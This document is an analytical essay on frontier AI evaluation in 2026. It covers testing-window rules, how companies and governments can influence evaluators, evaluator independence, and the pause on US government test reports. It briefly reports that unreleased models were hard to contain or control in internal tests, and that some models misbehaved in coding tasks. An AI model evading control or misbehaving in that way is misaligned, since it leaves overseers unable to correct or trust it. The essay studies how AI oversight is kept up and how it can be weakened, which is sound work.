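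The AI Office prefers to start with "technical compliance dialogues" and to use its formal powers if these are not sufficient, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. The Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In November, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that the Commission had also asked OpenAI and Anthropic about recent safety incidents. None of the steps in these accounts was a fine or a recall over short testing.

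Staffing is one constraint on enforcement. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 people when enforcement began. The experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter had called for 100 in the AI Office's safety unit. Uuk summarises an open letter complaining that the strictest duties rest on what companies declare about themselves, and calling for the EU to build the capacity to check those claims, including evaluation results.

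### The AEF-1 standard

The AI Evaluator Forum's standard, AEF-1, sets minimum conditions for external evaluations, including rules on conflicts of interest. According to a passage miclchen quotes from it, at least 20 business days are "often necessary" for assessing "substantially novel systems". This is narrower than the EU's wording because it excludes minor updates and does not extend to "most" evaluations. AEF-1 is a private standard that no regulator enforces, but an evaluator can cite it when negotiating with a company, and can refuse the work or publish a caveat if the company offers less time.

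### The American order and the August framework

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on June 2, 2026. The order covers only models whose hacking abilities reach a certain threshold. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses classified tests to decide which models reach it. A model that was dangerous in biology but weak at hacking would fall outside the order.

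The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the order has no public definition of a covered model. It adds that the NSA's director both sets the standard and judges which models meet it, so no outside expert can catch a mistake. Developers can, however, ask the government whether a model they are still building would be covered.

A developer that takes part gives the government access for "up to 30 days" before it releases the model to other trusted partners, such as companies that run critical infrastructure. General release may come later still. The American figure is a maximum, so a company that gave the government two days would still comply with the order, whereas the EU's 20 days are a suggested minimum. The two periods are similar in length, since 30 calendar days contain 20 to 22 weekdays.

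The order does not let the government hold back a release, and it expressly rules out using this section to create a mandatory licence or clearance for new models. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* that the August framework implementing the order is also voluntary and consists of cybersecurity tests. The framework's text was still unpublished in September.

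Even so, the government has influenced releases by other means. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the administration had required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced hacking abilities. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to trusted partners at the government's request. A company might therefore find it hard to refuse a "voluntary" review. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) calls the order voluntary in form but points to the substantial machinery it sets up. The Congressional Research Service still sees possible gaps, since major developers could decline, the criteria could be too narrow, or the review could be too short to find the risks.

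### Anthropic's framework and Amodei's waiting period

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in June 2026 that the order should go further and make testing mandatory. He wanted tests to cover cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research (Axios, *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*, 2026).

Under one option in Anthropic's (2026) framework, a government agency could act against a company solely because an independent evaluator lacked the time or access for a sound evaluation. The agency could seek fines, bar the company from releasing further models until it corrected the problem, or in extreme cases restrict models already in use. The framework would apply to developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ computing operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research.

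The framework doesn't specify a number of days, so a company and an evaluator could still disagree about how much time is enough. The evaluator would mainly review the company's latest risk report, which is due every six months. The framework would not necessarily require an outside evaluation before each new model is launched.

In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed principles for legislation, including mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and government power to block risky training. It also proposed waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary, also lists embedded evaluators and a "speed limit" on self-improving AI among the principles. These proposals are not legally binding.

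A testing period gives evaluators time to find out whether a particular model is safe enough to release. The waiting period would limit how quickly one generation of AI can speed up work on the next, even if the tests found nothing wrong. If building each model took no time, a 60-day wait would still allow at most six such steps a year, and a 90-day wait four. Evaluators could test the model during the wait, but a 20-day testing rule alone would not stop a company from immediately using its new model to work on the next one.

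### How the documented windows compare

The table below converts some of the documented testing windows into weekdays, ignoring public holidays.

| Model and evaluator | Weekdays | Share of 20 business days |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, private red-team firms | 26 of access before general release, 17 before the preview | 130%, or 85% |
| GPT-5, METR | 20 of access, about 15 of work | 100%, or 75% |
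| o3, METR | 11 to 15 of work | 55–75% |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR | About 10 of work | 50% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, UK AISI | 6 of testing | 30% |
| GPT-5.5, SecureBio | 6 of testing | 30% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, CAISI | 5 of access | 25% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, UK AISI | 3 of work | 15% |
| GPT-6 Astra, Apollo Research | 3 of access | 15% |

Only two of these testing windows reached 20 business days, and METR's did so only if every day of access is counted. A shorter window does not prove that a company broke the EU code, because its own staff or other evaluators may have had more time, and a small update such as GPT-5.1-Codex-Max may not need four weeks.

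Giving Apollo 20 business days with Astra instead of three would have added 17 business days, or about three and a half weeks, to the schedule if the extra testing didn't overlap with other work. But OpenAI was already delaying the model for several weeks to strengthen its protections. Apollo could have done some of the extra testing in that time, although on a less finished version.

### Why companies might want a fixed minimum

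A company that tests for longer than its rivals bears the cost of the delay alone. Suppose two companies are ready to release at the same time, and each would like four more weeks of testing. If only one waits, the other gets four weeks of sales without competition. If both wait, neither gets a head start. Each may prefer that both wait and still release early, because it can't be sure what the other will do. A minimum testing period that binds both companies removes that uncertainty.

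In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) made a similar argument in September about the pace of AI development, warning of a commercially driven "race to the bottom". In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed about the race but questioned whether the industry should regulate itself, and noted that Anthropic was then winning. The leading company may have the least to lose from a rule that slows everyone. A legal minimum enforced by a regulator would answer Karpf's objection better than an agreement among companies.

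If a model is ready a week late and the launch date is fixed, evaluators lose a week of testing. A minimum testing period would require the developer to delay the launch instead. Evaluators could also plan their staffing around a known period, and a regulator can count days more easily than it can judge whether the time was "appropriate".

### What a delay would cost

During a testing period, people go without whatever a better model would have done for them. Amodei, who wants to slow AI down, also cites his father's death from a disease that became curable a few years later as a personal reason for urgency. How much people lose depends on whether the delays add up. If a company keeps training its next model while evaluators test the current one for four weeks, each model arrives four weeks late, but the delay doesn't grow from one model to the next. With Amodei's waiting period, the delays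 could add up, because the company would have to wait before using each new model to help build the next. Five waits of 60 days come to 300 days, though the real delay would be shorter if staff made progress without the new model.

New models can also be safer than the ones they replace. Astra misbehaved less than GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's replayed coding tasks, so testing it for four more weeks would have kept people using Sol for longer. The EU code's exception for similarly safe models helps when a new model simply repairs an old one, but it probably would not have helped with Astra, which was also far better at hacking.

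The objection with the most political weight is that rivals may not wait. In May 2026, Trump called off the signing of an earlier draft of the executive order hours beforehand, reportedly after his former AI adviser David Sacks raised concerns, according to the lobbying firm BGR (2026). *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing* (binarybreakaway, 2026) quotes Trump as saying he did not want to "get in the way of that lead". In June he signed a scaled-back version, but some still disputed the 30-day review.

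In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka estimated from benchmark scores that the best model with downloadable weights, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. If American companies waited four extra weeks and Kimi's developer did not, the gap between public models would shrink by almost a third, from about 13 weeks to nine. A single wait of 60 to 90 days could close between two thirds and all of that gap if it delayed the next model by its full length.

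By this estimate, a four-week testing rule would cut the lead once, to nine weeks, and the lead would stay there if both sides kept developing at the same speed. Raschka compared public models, so a company that kept working during the test would not fall behind in its internal development. The gap in a dangerous skill may also differ from an average over benchmarks. In October, Epoch AI estimated the gap in hacking at six to seven months.

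Testing a closed model can achieve less when open models are only a few months behind. If anyone can soon download a similarly capable model and remove its safeguards, holding back the closed one gives the world only those few months to prepare. That time is most useful if defenders get the closed model first, which is the aim of the American order.

### Periods scaled to risk

A four-week minimum would be too long for many small updates and could be too short for a large jump in ability, since GPT-4's testers reportedly took two months to find some of what it could do. Rules could vary the period with the risk, as the EU code already loosely does. Charnock and colleagues suggest more than 20 business days for step changes in ability.

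A scaled rule could also save evaluators time. Suppose a company makes ten releases in a year: six small updates, three ordinary new models and one large jump. A flat rule of 20 business days would require 200 days of evaluation. A scaled rule that set 5 days for each update, 20 for each ordinary model and 40 for the large jump would require 130, while doubling the testing time for the riskiest model.

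Someone has to judge how risky a model is before the full test. Under the EU code, the company makes that judgment, and it benefits from calling a model a small update. Small updates can also add up, since ten successive gains of 3% make a total gain of 34%. A rule can limit this by comparing each update with the last fully tested model. The code's definition of a reference model comes close to doing this.

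Thresholds for the different periods would also need reliable measurements. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) criticised OpenAI's June plan for regulation because its measurement methods, thresholds and assessor bodies were far less developed than its provisions for overriding state law. A single fixed period avoids much of this work, which is a good reason to start with one.

A workable compromise would make 20 business days the default and require the company to justify any shorter period to a regulator before release. Evaluators could start with quick tests on a checkpoint and ask for more time if the results came close to a dangerous level. The regulator would need enough staff to answer within days and the power to delay a launch until it had answered.

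## How AI companies can influence their evaluators

An outside evaluator usually needs something from the company whose model it tests, such as access to the next model, a fee or permission to publish. This gives it a reason to soften an unfavourable finding when

**q × V > C**

Here *q* is how much candour raises the evaluator's chance of losing future access or income, *V* is the value of that access or income, and *C* is the value of candour to the evaluator, including its reputation and its staff's wish to be honest.

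Suppose, hypothetically, that a candid report raises the chance that a company ends its relationship with an evaluator from 5% to 15%, so *q* is 10 percentage points. If the relationship is worth $4 million to the evaluator, candour has an expected cost of $400,000. An evaluator that values candour at $250,000 then has a reason to soften its report. If it works with several companies and would lose only $1 million, the expected cost falls to $100,000, and it does better to publish the finding unchanged.

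A company can get softer reports without threatening the evaluator, because *q* is the evaluator's own guess about how the company will react. An evaluator that fears punishment may soften its report even if the company would never punish criticism.

The value of *C* depends on how much the evaluator softens its findings. Reversing a conclusion could ruin the evaluator's reputation if anyone found out, but leaving out one awkward sentence would do it little harm. The model therefore predicts that influence will affect wording, emphasis and the choice of questions well before it affects a main conclusion.

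A company can also get favourable results from honest evaluators by choosing which of them to invite. Suppose five such evaluators differ in strictness, and their estimates of a risk are normally distributed around the true value. If the company always invites the most lenient of the five, the estimates it gets will be too low by 1.16 standard deviations on average.

An evaluator may have a reason to soften a finding and still not do it. Showing that a company changed a finding would require an earlier draft, an account from a person involved or an admission by the evaluator. There is much more public evidence that companies have opportunities to influence evaluators than that they have changed findings.

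### Access to the next model

Even a government evaluator can lose access, as AISI did with Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic gave no public reason, so the case shows that companies can cut off an evaluator's access, but not that Anthropic did so to punish or reward anyone.

METR came closest to admitting influence in its Frontier Risk Report of May 2026. It stands by its conclusions, but wrote that its work "relies on developing and maintaining strong working relationships with companies", and that this had affected the project. This was one reason it let companies withdraw silently. It also set a relatively high bar for contesting their redactions, and tried not to invite obvious comparisons between companies on ability or safety. In some cases it left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment.

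Those omissions are at most mild evidence of influence, since many careful editors would cut a weak and marginal claim about any organisation. The lack of comparisons matters more, because METR had private information from four of the largest developers, and customers and regulators can put more pressure on a company if they know its safeguards are worse than its rivals'. These concessions also fit the model, since they affect emphasis and detail but not METR's main conclusion.

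A reader commenting on METR's summary of the report argued that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation. METR's dealings with Anthropic suggest that an evaluator can still criticize a company publicly without losing access. In May, METR published its judgment that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. Three months later, METR staff began an eleven-week assessment inside the company, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). In October, Anthropic announced that it had started giving a METR team access similar to an employee's.

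Anthropic also had reasons to keep working with METR. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that it had signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. Few organisations have METR's experience, so refusing to work with it would have made that pledge harder to keep. A less established evaluator might not expect the same treatment after a critical report.

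### Payment and free services

Anthropic pays one of its evaluators directly. On September 18, 2026, it announced that the consulting firm Accenture would place evaluators inside Anthropic to attack its models, assess their alignment and test their safeguards. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will lead the work. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for such evaluations.

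Accenture has other interests in Anthropic's success. In December 2025, Anthropic (2025) announced that the two companies were forming a joint business group and that about 30,000 Accenture staff would receive training on Claude. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Accenture also has the largest deployment of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. An alarming finding about Claude could therefore make it harder for Accenture to sell its own services, even if Anthropic did nothing in response.

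On the other hand, Accenture has many clients besides Anthropic, so it could survive losing this contract more easily than a small evaluator could. Some of those clients also rely on its advice about which AI systems to use, and it could lose their trust by producing a misleading evaluation.

Anthropic said that money for evaluators should come from pooled or government sources, and that it was paying Accenture directly because neither existed yet. It also acknowledged that no standards existed for what embedded evaluators may see or how they should report their findings. In an October post that named Accenture as one of its evaluators, Anthropic wrote that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Whether Accenture meets that condition depends on how much its business with Anthropic, including the consulting work built around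 Claude, is worth to it.

The announcement came before Accenture had reported any findings from this work, so the contract is evidence of an opportunity for influence only.

METR takes no payment from the companies, but it uses their models for free, for research and engineering as well as for evaluations. Bot Mutiny reports that in the assessment of Anthropic that ended in October, METR used this free access mostly to analyse data.

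If a company stopped providing free tokens, METR could use donations to pay for public models, but it could not buy access to an unreleased model that way. Access is therefore probably a larger part of *V* for METR than the tokens are, and refusing payment does not remove that part.

### Donors

Evaluators can also receive money from a company's employees. Transluce, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems and builds tools for overseeing them, received 6% of its 2025 revenue from OpenAI employees and 32% from Anthropic employees, as unrestricted donations from their personal holdings. Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy* states that it received nothing from the companies themselves. The policy allows paid evaluations but states that Transluce had carried out none by November 3, 2026.

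Together these donations made up 38% of Transluce's revenue, with Anthropic employees alone contributing almost a third. The 38% may leave out donors with similar interests, such as former employees who still owned shares, because Transluce counts donors as company employees only if they worked there when they donated.

It is hard to know how these donors would try to influence an evaluator, or whether they would try at all. An Anthropic engineer who gives money to an outside evaluator may want stricter testing and welcome a critical report. That engineer, or another donor, may also have most of their savings in company shares and could lose money if the report lowered the share price.

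Transluce refuses funding that would give a donor editorial control. It also bars anyone with a significant financial interest in a developer from evaluating that developer's systems. These rules limit direct interference and personal conflicts, but Transluce's budget still depends partly on donations from employees of companies it may evaluate. METR, by contrast, accepts no donations made by, or at the direction of, employees of frontier AI companies.

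### Careers and personal ties

*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) extended the criticism from individual donations to the whole field. Bak-Coleman criticised an open letter from the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations, which called on frontier AI companies to use "meaningfully independent" evaluators. He asked whether the Forum's own members were independent and traced their connections to AI companies and to charities that fund work on AI risk.

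For example, Page Hedley, chief executive of the evaluation group Guidelight, had worked as a policy and ethics adviser at OpenAI and then for Longview Philanthropy, one of these funders. A METR board member had also earlier been a founding adviser to Transluce. Bak-Coleman described a general pattern in which billionaires invest in AI companies and also fund charities, the charities support evaluators, and staff move between all of them.

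Bak-Coleman then applied a test from METR's own conflict-of-interest policy, which is whether a reasonable outsider who knew every detail would trust an assessment materially less. Bak-Coleman asked how readers would feel about a similar arrangement among oil companies, a charity funded by their investors, and an environmental group that judged those companies. Some investors have given away their stakes and some former employees have sold their shares, but Bak-Coleman argued that the structure and the public's perception of it matter, whatever individuals intend.

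This is a reasonable argument about whether the public should be expected to trust these evaluators. It is weaker evidence of bias, because it relies on connections and includes no example of an evaluator changing a finding. It also groups together ties that create different incentives. A former employee who has sold all their shares gains nothing financially from a favourable report, while someone who hopes to work for the company next year may gain a great deal, even if their present employer takes no money from AI companies.

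METR and people in the industry had answered similar criticism in September, after *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reported some of METR's personal ties to AI companies. One of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face incident is married to Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who had recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. An Anthropic employee had also left to work at METR.

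METR replied that Christiano joined the board after the investigation had ended, and has said it takes no money from frontier AI companies. The timing is a good answer to the question about that investigation, but METR would still have to manage the tie in later work on OpenAI. AI companies and safety officials told Curi that the research community has always been small and that people from frontier companies are well suited to evaluating models. That explains why such ties are common, and replacing everyone who has them would probably make the tests worse, but the ties could still affect what evaluators conclude.

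### Control over publication

A company that shares private information with an evaluator usually keeps some control over what the evaluator may publish. METR's terms varied during 2026, even between two reviews of Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic could veto the whole of *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). For *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (METR, 2026), it instead had the right to redact non-public information. METR published the second review together with a broader study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's work, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026).

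| METR's work in 2026 | What the company could do | What METR reported |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier Risk Report, May (Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) | Redact or anonymise its private information, or withdraw silently before approving the release of any; no right to approve the report | Companies removed some supporting detail; unless the report noted otherwise, nothing else redacted was important to the conclusions |
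| Evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, June (OpenAI) | Review and approve the text, and legally block conclusions based on private information | No changes to conclusions, takeaways or tone |
| Review of the section on misalignment, October (Anthropic) | Veto publication or redact any part | No redactions and no changed conclusions; minor changes to wording and method |
| Assessment of research speed, November (Anthropic) | Redact private information, though METR could disclose that it had done so and whether findings depended on it | Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative; METR freely shared its main conclusions |

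For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR and OpenAI had an informal understanding that the company would check the text for confidential information and not interfere with conclusions about safety. METR thinks it is very reasonable for developers to check for accidental disclosures, but it warned readers that OpenAI had the legal right to block some conclusions about risk. Readers can't compare the drafts, so their only evidence that OpenAI did not change the findings is METR's statement. METR had some reason to reassure them, but its statement is more believable because it also volunteered the warning.

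A right that a company never uses can still influence a report. If evaluators expect the company to object to a paragraph, they may leave it out of the first draft, and could then truthfully say that the company removed nothing. None of METR's statements shows that this happened, but a record of the company's edits would miss this kind of omission, which is one of the easiest ways to soften a report.

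Anthropic's redactions in November were much more extensive. The company described them as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". That is a plausible reason, because the assessment examined how Anthropic was making faster progress, and rivals could copy whatever worked. But Anthropic could give the same reason for removing embarrassing evidence, and outsiders who have not seen the redacted material cannot check whether it did.

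METR reduced this problem by publishing a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Its main conclusion was that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR was highly uncertain about this estimate and would not have been surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times as fast. It also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. The redactions therefore made it harder for readers to judge the estimate, since another expert who saw the same evidence might have reached a different one.

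When a company redacts evidence, it matters whether the evaluator can still report a conclusion based on everything it saw. Suppose an evaluator has ten pieces of evidence, six worrying and four reassuring, and the company redacts five of the worrying ones, leaving readers with one worrying piece and four reassuring ones. If the evaluator may publish only what follows from those five, its report will be much too favourable. If it may state its conclusion from all ten, readers can still learn the right answer, though they have to trust the evaluator.

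METR did publish criticism under these terms. In August, Anthropic had told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the report was less certain and described a factor above two as plausible. Brinsa adds that METR used figures in the private version to calculate 1.97 for one of the company's main indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". METR also considered it plausible that Anthropic's models of July 15 had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold, although it agreed that catastrophic risks from them were low.

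This is good evidence that Anthropic's control over publication did not prevent an unwelcome finding. But Anthropic's chief executive was already warning publicly that AI development was moving too fast, so a report of rapid progress may have been less unwelcome to Anthropic than to a company that denied the problem. The criticism of Anthropic's own report is stronger evidence, because it suggested that Anthropic could have given the public a more informative account.

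Anthropic gave up some of its editorial control in October. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that the six METR evaluators with employee-like access can publish their conclusions about the safety of Claude without a company veto. This makes it harder for Anthropic to suppress a conclusion, but the November assessment shows that the company can still keep much of the evidence from the public.

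### Pressure on a company's own staff

Staff evaluators depend on the company for their salary and career, and often own shares in it, so *V* can be very large for them. Managers can also influence the result by setting the deadline.

In July 2024, the Washington Post reported that OpenAI staff felt pressured to complete a new set of safety tests on GPT-4o in about a week to meet the May launch date. Some employees complained that the company had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe to release. A member of the testing team said the week was enough to complete the tests but acknowledged that the schedule was tight. OpenAI denied cutting corners but conceded that the launch was stressful for its teams. The account supports the claim that managers limited the time for testing, but not that they altered any results.

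Some answers in Anthropic's staff survey about Claude Opus 4.6 changed after the company contacted the five employees whose first answers pointed to a greater risk. METR saw no sign that Anthropic had pressed them hard, and they may have misunderstood the question. But their first answers counted against Anthropic's conclusion. If Anthropic did not also question employees whose answers pointed to a lower risk, the follow-up could correct only mistakes that overstated the risk.

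A more serious dispute began when OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. According to Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026), The Wall Street Journal first reported the dismissals on October 1, 2026, and linked them to the alleged sharing of confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. On October 8, the three published a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups denying that they had mishandled sensitive information.

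OpenAI replied the next day that an investigation had found "they violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It called this a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It did not publicly describe what each person had done.

ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that, according to Korbak, the company objected to how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face incident. He said that talking to METR was his job and that OpenAI gave him no further details. According to the letter, Balesni worked with other companies on keeping AI systems possible to monitor, and removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them. Balesni believes OpenAI fired all three researchers for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests.

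The public evidence is not enough to tell who is right. A company must be able to enforce rules on confidential information, and safety researchers can break those rules too. But if Korbak's explanation is accurate, OpenAI punished an employee over contact with an evaluator it had invited.

The dismissals could discourage other staff in either case. The three researchers wrote that communications about their firing had made former colleagues afraid to speak and work as they had before. If employees don't know which conversation broke the rules, they may avoid permitted conversations too. In the model, this raises their estimate of *q*. Their caution also affects outside evaluators, who often depend on staff to explain a company's systems and tell them where to look.

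METR released its detailed report on the Hugging Face incident in late August, more than a month before the dismissals became public, so the dismissals cannot have changed it. They could only affect what employees tell evaluators in later investigations, and any such effect would be hard to see because nobody publishes the questions that employees choose not to answer.

In November, employees at both OpenAI and Anthropic expressed a broader fear that executives would choose profits over safety. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with the companies' internal debates. The sources said that unreleased models had been difficult or impossible to contain or control in internal tests, and that many employees no longer believed these models could be released safely. Some thought researchers could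 fix the problem, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

OpenAI responded that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company may slow down or hold back even when doing so harms its own interests. It cited delays in the early training of a recent model, which had allowed more time for security work.

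These accounts mainly describe what employees fear executives will do. Mills does not describe a case in which executives overruled a test result and released one of these models, and the models remain unreleased, which is some evidence of restraint. The sources are anonymous, and worried employees may be more willing to talk to a reporter. Still, there are enough sources that the complaint is unlikely to come from just a few unhappy people at one company.

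### The charge that evaluators lean towards alarm

Some critics suspect evaluators of the opposite bias. Curi reports that people had singled out evaluators, including some at METR, for close ties to effective altruism as well as to AI companies. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and many of its members think advanced AI could threaten human survival. An evaluator with that background might read an ambiguous result as a sign of danger.

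Donors can strengthen this tendency. Those who give because they fear AI may lose interest if an evaluator keeps finding that AI models are safe. The same model then applies in reverse, where *V* is the value of future donations and *q* is the added chance of losing them after a reassuring report. An evaluator that refuses company money could face more of this pressure because it depends more on donors.

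METR's funders include a fund run by Longview Philanthropy, which Bak-Coleman counts as part of effective altruism. They also include the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation and the UK's AISI, and METR earns a small part of its income from a contract with the European AI Office. This variety makes METR less dependent on any one group of donors, though most of its funders may still prefer an evaluator that takes AI risks seriously.

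The two biases might not cancel out. An evaluator could exaggerate how dangerous AI is in general while being too lenient about a particular company's behavior. That combination might suit both its donors and the company, since a report that a model is alarmingly capable can also advertise the model. Curi notes that some AI tests grew out of efforts to market what new models could do.

METR's published findings do not fit a simple bias towards either alarm or the companies. METR declined to rely on its very high estimate of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, concluded that the model was below OpenAI's critical threshold, and agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the July models were low. But it also criticized two of Anthropic's risk reports. A smaller bias in either direction cannot be ruled out, because nobody knows what a neutral evaluator would have written.

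### How to test for either bias

Researchers could test whether ties to AI companies make evaluators more lenient by giving them the same transcripts under different labels. Some evaluators would see no company name, and others would see the name of a company that gives them access to its models or whose employees fund them. More lenient judgments from the second group would be direct evidence of softening. Researchers could also test whether ties to effective altruism make evaluators more alarmed by giving unlabelled transcripts to groups with and without those ties, including some cases in which experts had already established what the model did.

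Such an experiment would need many judgments to detect a small effect. Suppose evaluators call 30% of unlabelled transcripts serious, and labelling them with a company's name lowers this to 24%. Researchers would need about 860 independent judgments under each condition for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. One large evaluation can produce enough transcripts, but finding enough qualified people to read them would be harder.

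Researchers could also test evaluators for bias by asking them to forecast specific events, such as another team finding a universal jailbreak within three months, and counting how often the events happened. If a well-calibrated evaluator gave 50 independent events a 20% chance each, about 10 should occur, and the number would fall between 5 and 15 about 95% of the time. Only two would suggest that the evaluator overstates risk, while 20 would suggest that it understates it. This method works for jailbreaks and common kinds of misbehaviour, but catastrophes are too rare to provide a useful score.

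To find out whether companies change reports, researchers would need the drafts from before and after company review, including drafts of reports that were never published. They would also need to track which evaluators got access to the next model. If critical evaluators lost access more often than favourable ones after similar work, that would be evidence that *q* is real. Anthropic's decision to give METR more access after the May review would count against it, but AISI's loss of access to Mythos 5.1 isn't evidence either way until someone explains why it happened.

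## Political pressure on government testers

On September 24, 2026, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until the US government had tested them. That request is a likely explanation for AISI's loss of access to Claude Mythos 5.1. Government testers do not need an AI company's money, but they work for politicians, who may want a particular result or want to keep the result from the public.

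A government can influence its testers without asking them to change a finding. It appoints their director and can dismiss one it dislikes. It sets their budget, which limits how many models they can test and how thoroughly. It chooses their supervisor, who hears about a worrying result first. It can also control what they publish, which models they see and how early they see them.

Government testers have incentives that resemble those of an evaluator that depends on a company. *V* is the job for a director and next year's budget for the agency. A director whose predecessor lasted four days will probably estimate that *q*, the added risk of losing the job by being candid, is high.

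A government that chooses which test reports to publish can mislead the public even if every report is honest. Suppose testers examine ten domestic and ten foreign models and find serious weaknesses in six of each. If the government publishes only the foreign reports, readers learn of six weak foreign models and no weak domestic ones.

### CAISSI from April to November 2026

CAISSI describes itself as a research unit that reports directly to the director of NIST, the standards agency within the Commerce Department. In practice, the White House was involved in its leadership from at least April, when the centre was still called CAISI.

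That month, Collin Burns, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, started as director on a Monday. The White House pushed him out that Thursday, according to a Washington Post report quoted in Slashdot's *White House Pushed Out New AI Official After Just Four Days* (2026). The Post's anonymous sources said officials were concerned about his work for Anthropic, which was in a bitter dispute with the administration.

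Burns would have overseen tests of a former employer's models, which raised a fair question about conflicts of interest. But officials could have raised it before hiring him, and the reported objection was only to Anthropic, although he had also worked at OpenAI. This suggests that the dispute mattered more than a general rule about past employers.

Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science during the first Trump administration, replaced Burns and resigned in July after three months. Quartz (2026) reports that the Commerce Department confirmed his departure without giving a reason and promised a new director within weeks. The head of NIST became acting director and still held that role in November.

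The Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed sources, reported on June 9 that administration officials had told the centre to pause its public reports on AI models while they implemented the president's new executive order. The officials included Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, who advises the president on cybersecurity. The centre was to keep testing models and working with other agencies. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises the story.

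The pause did not stop all publication. On July 8 the centre issued its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), a 21-page report on a Chinese model. Later that month the centre and AISI published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), on another Chinese model. NIST also lists a draft guide to measuring uplift, open for public comment until February 2027. The Associated Press therefore overstated the pause when it said in November that the centre had stopped publishing its research.

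These later publications cover Chinese models and general methods, so the pause seems to have mainly affected findings about American models. Officials might do this to protect sensitive information about the most capable models, or to avoid embarrassing American companies.

Members of both parties objected. In June, the Republican senator Ted Budd wrote to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. Budd (2026) supported the effort to secure critical systems but asked them to let the centre publish its research "to the extent possible". He argued that published findings help other researchers, and that the centre's reports on the Chinese company DeepSeek had helped businesses avoid unsafe models.

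On August 13, Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee that studies competition with China, asked the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, to justify the changes of director and the block on reports. Khanna (2026) said that Fall, too, had been ousted. The Commerce Department neither confirmed nor ruled this out in its statement. Khanna also asked why the department had removed documents about the centre's testing agreements with companies. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that the documents covered agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, and that the department removed them in May without explanation.

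Khanna's letter cites reports that the centre had stopped publishing its findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models, although it was supposed to publish such evaluations where appropriate under the administration's own AI plan. If those reports are right, the administration does not simply publish whatever makes Chinese models look bad.

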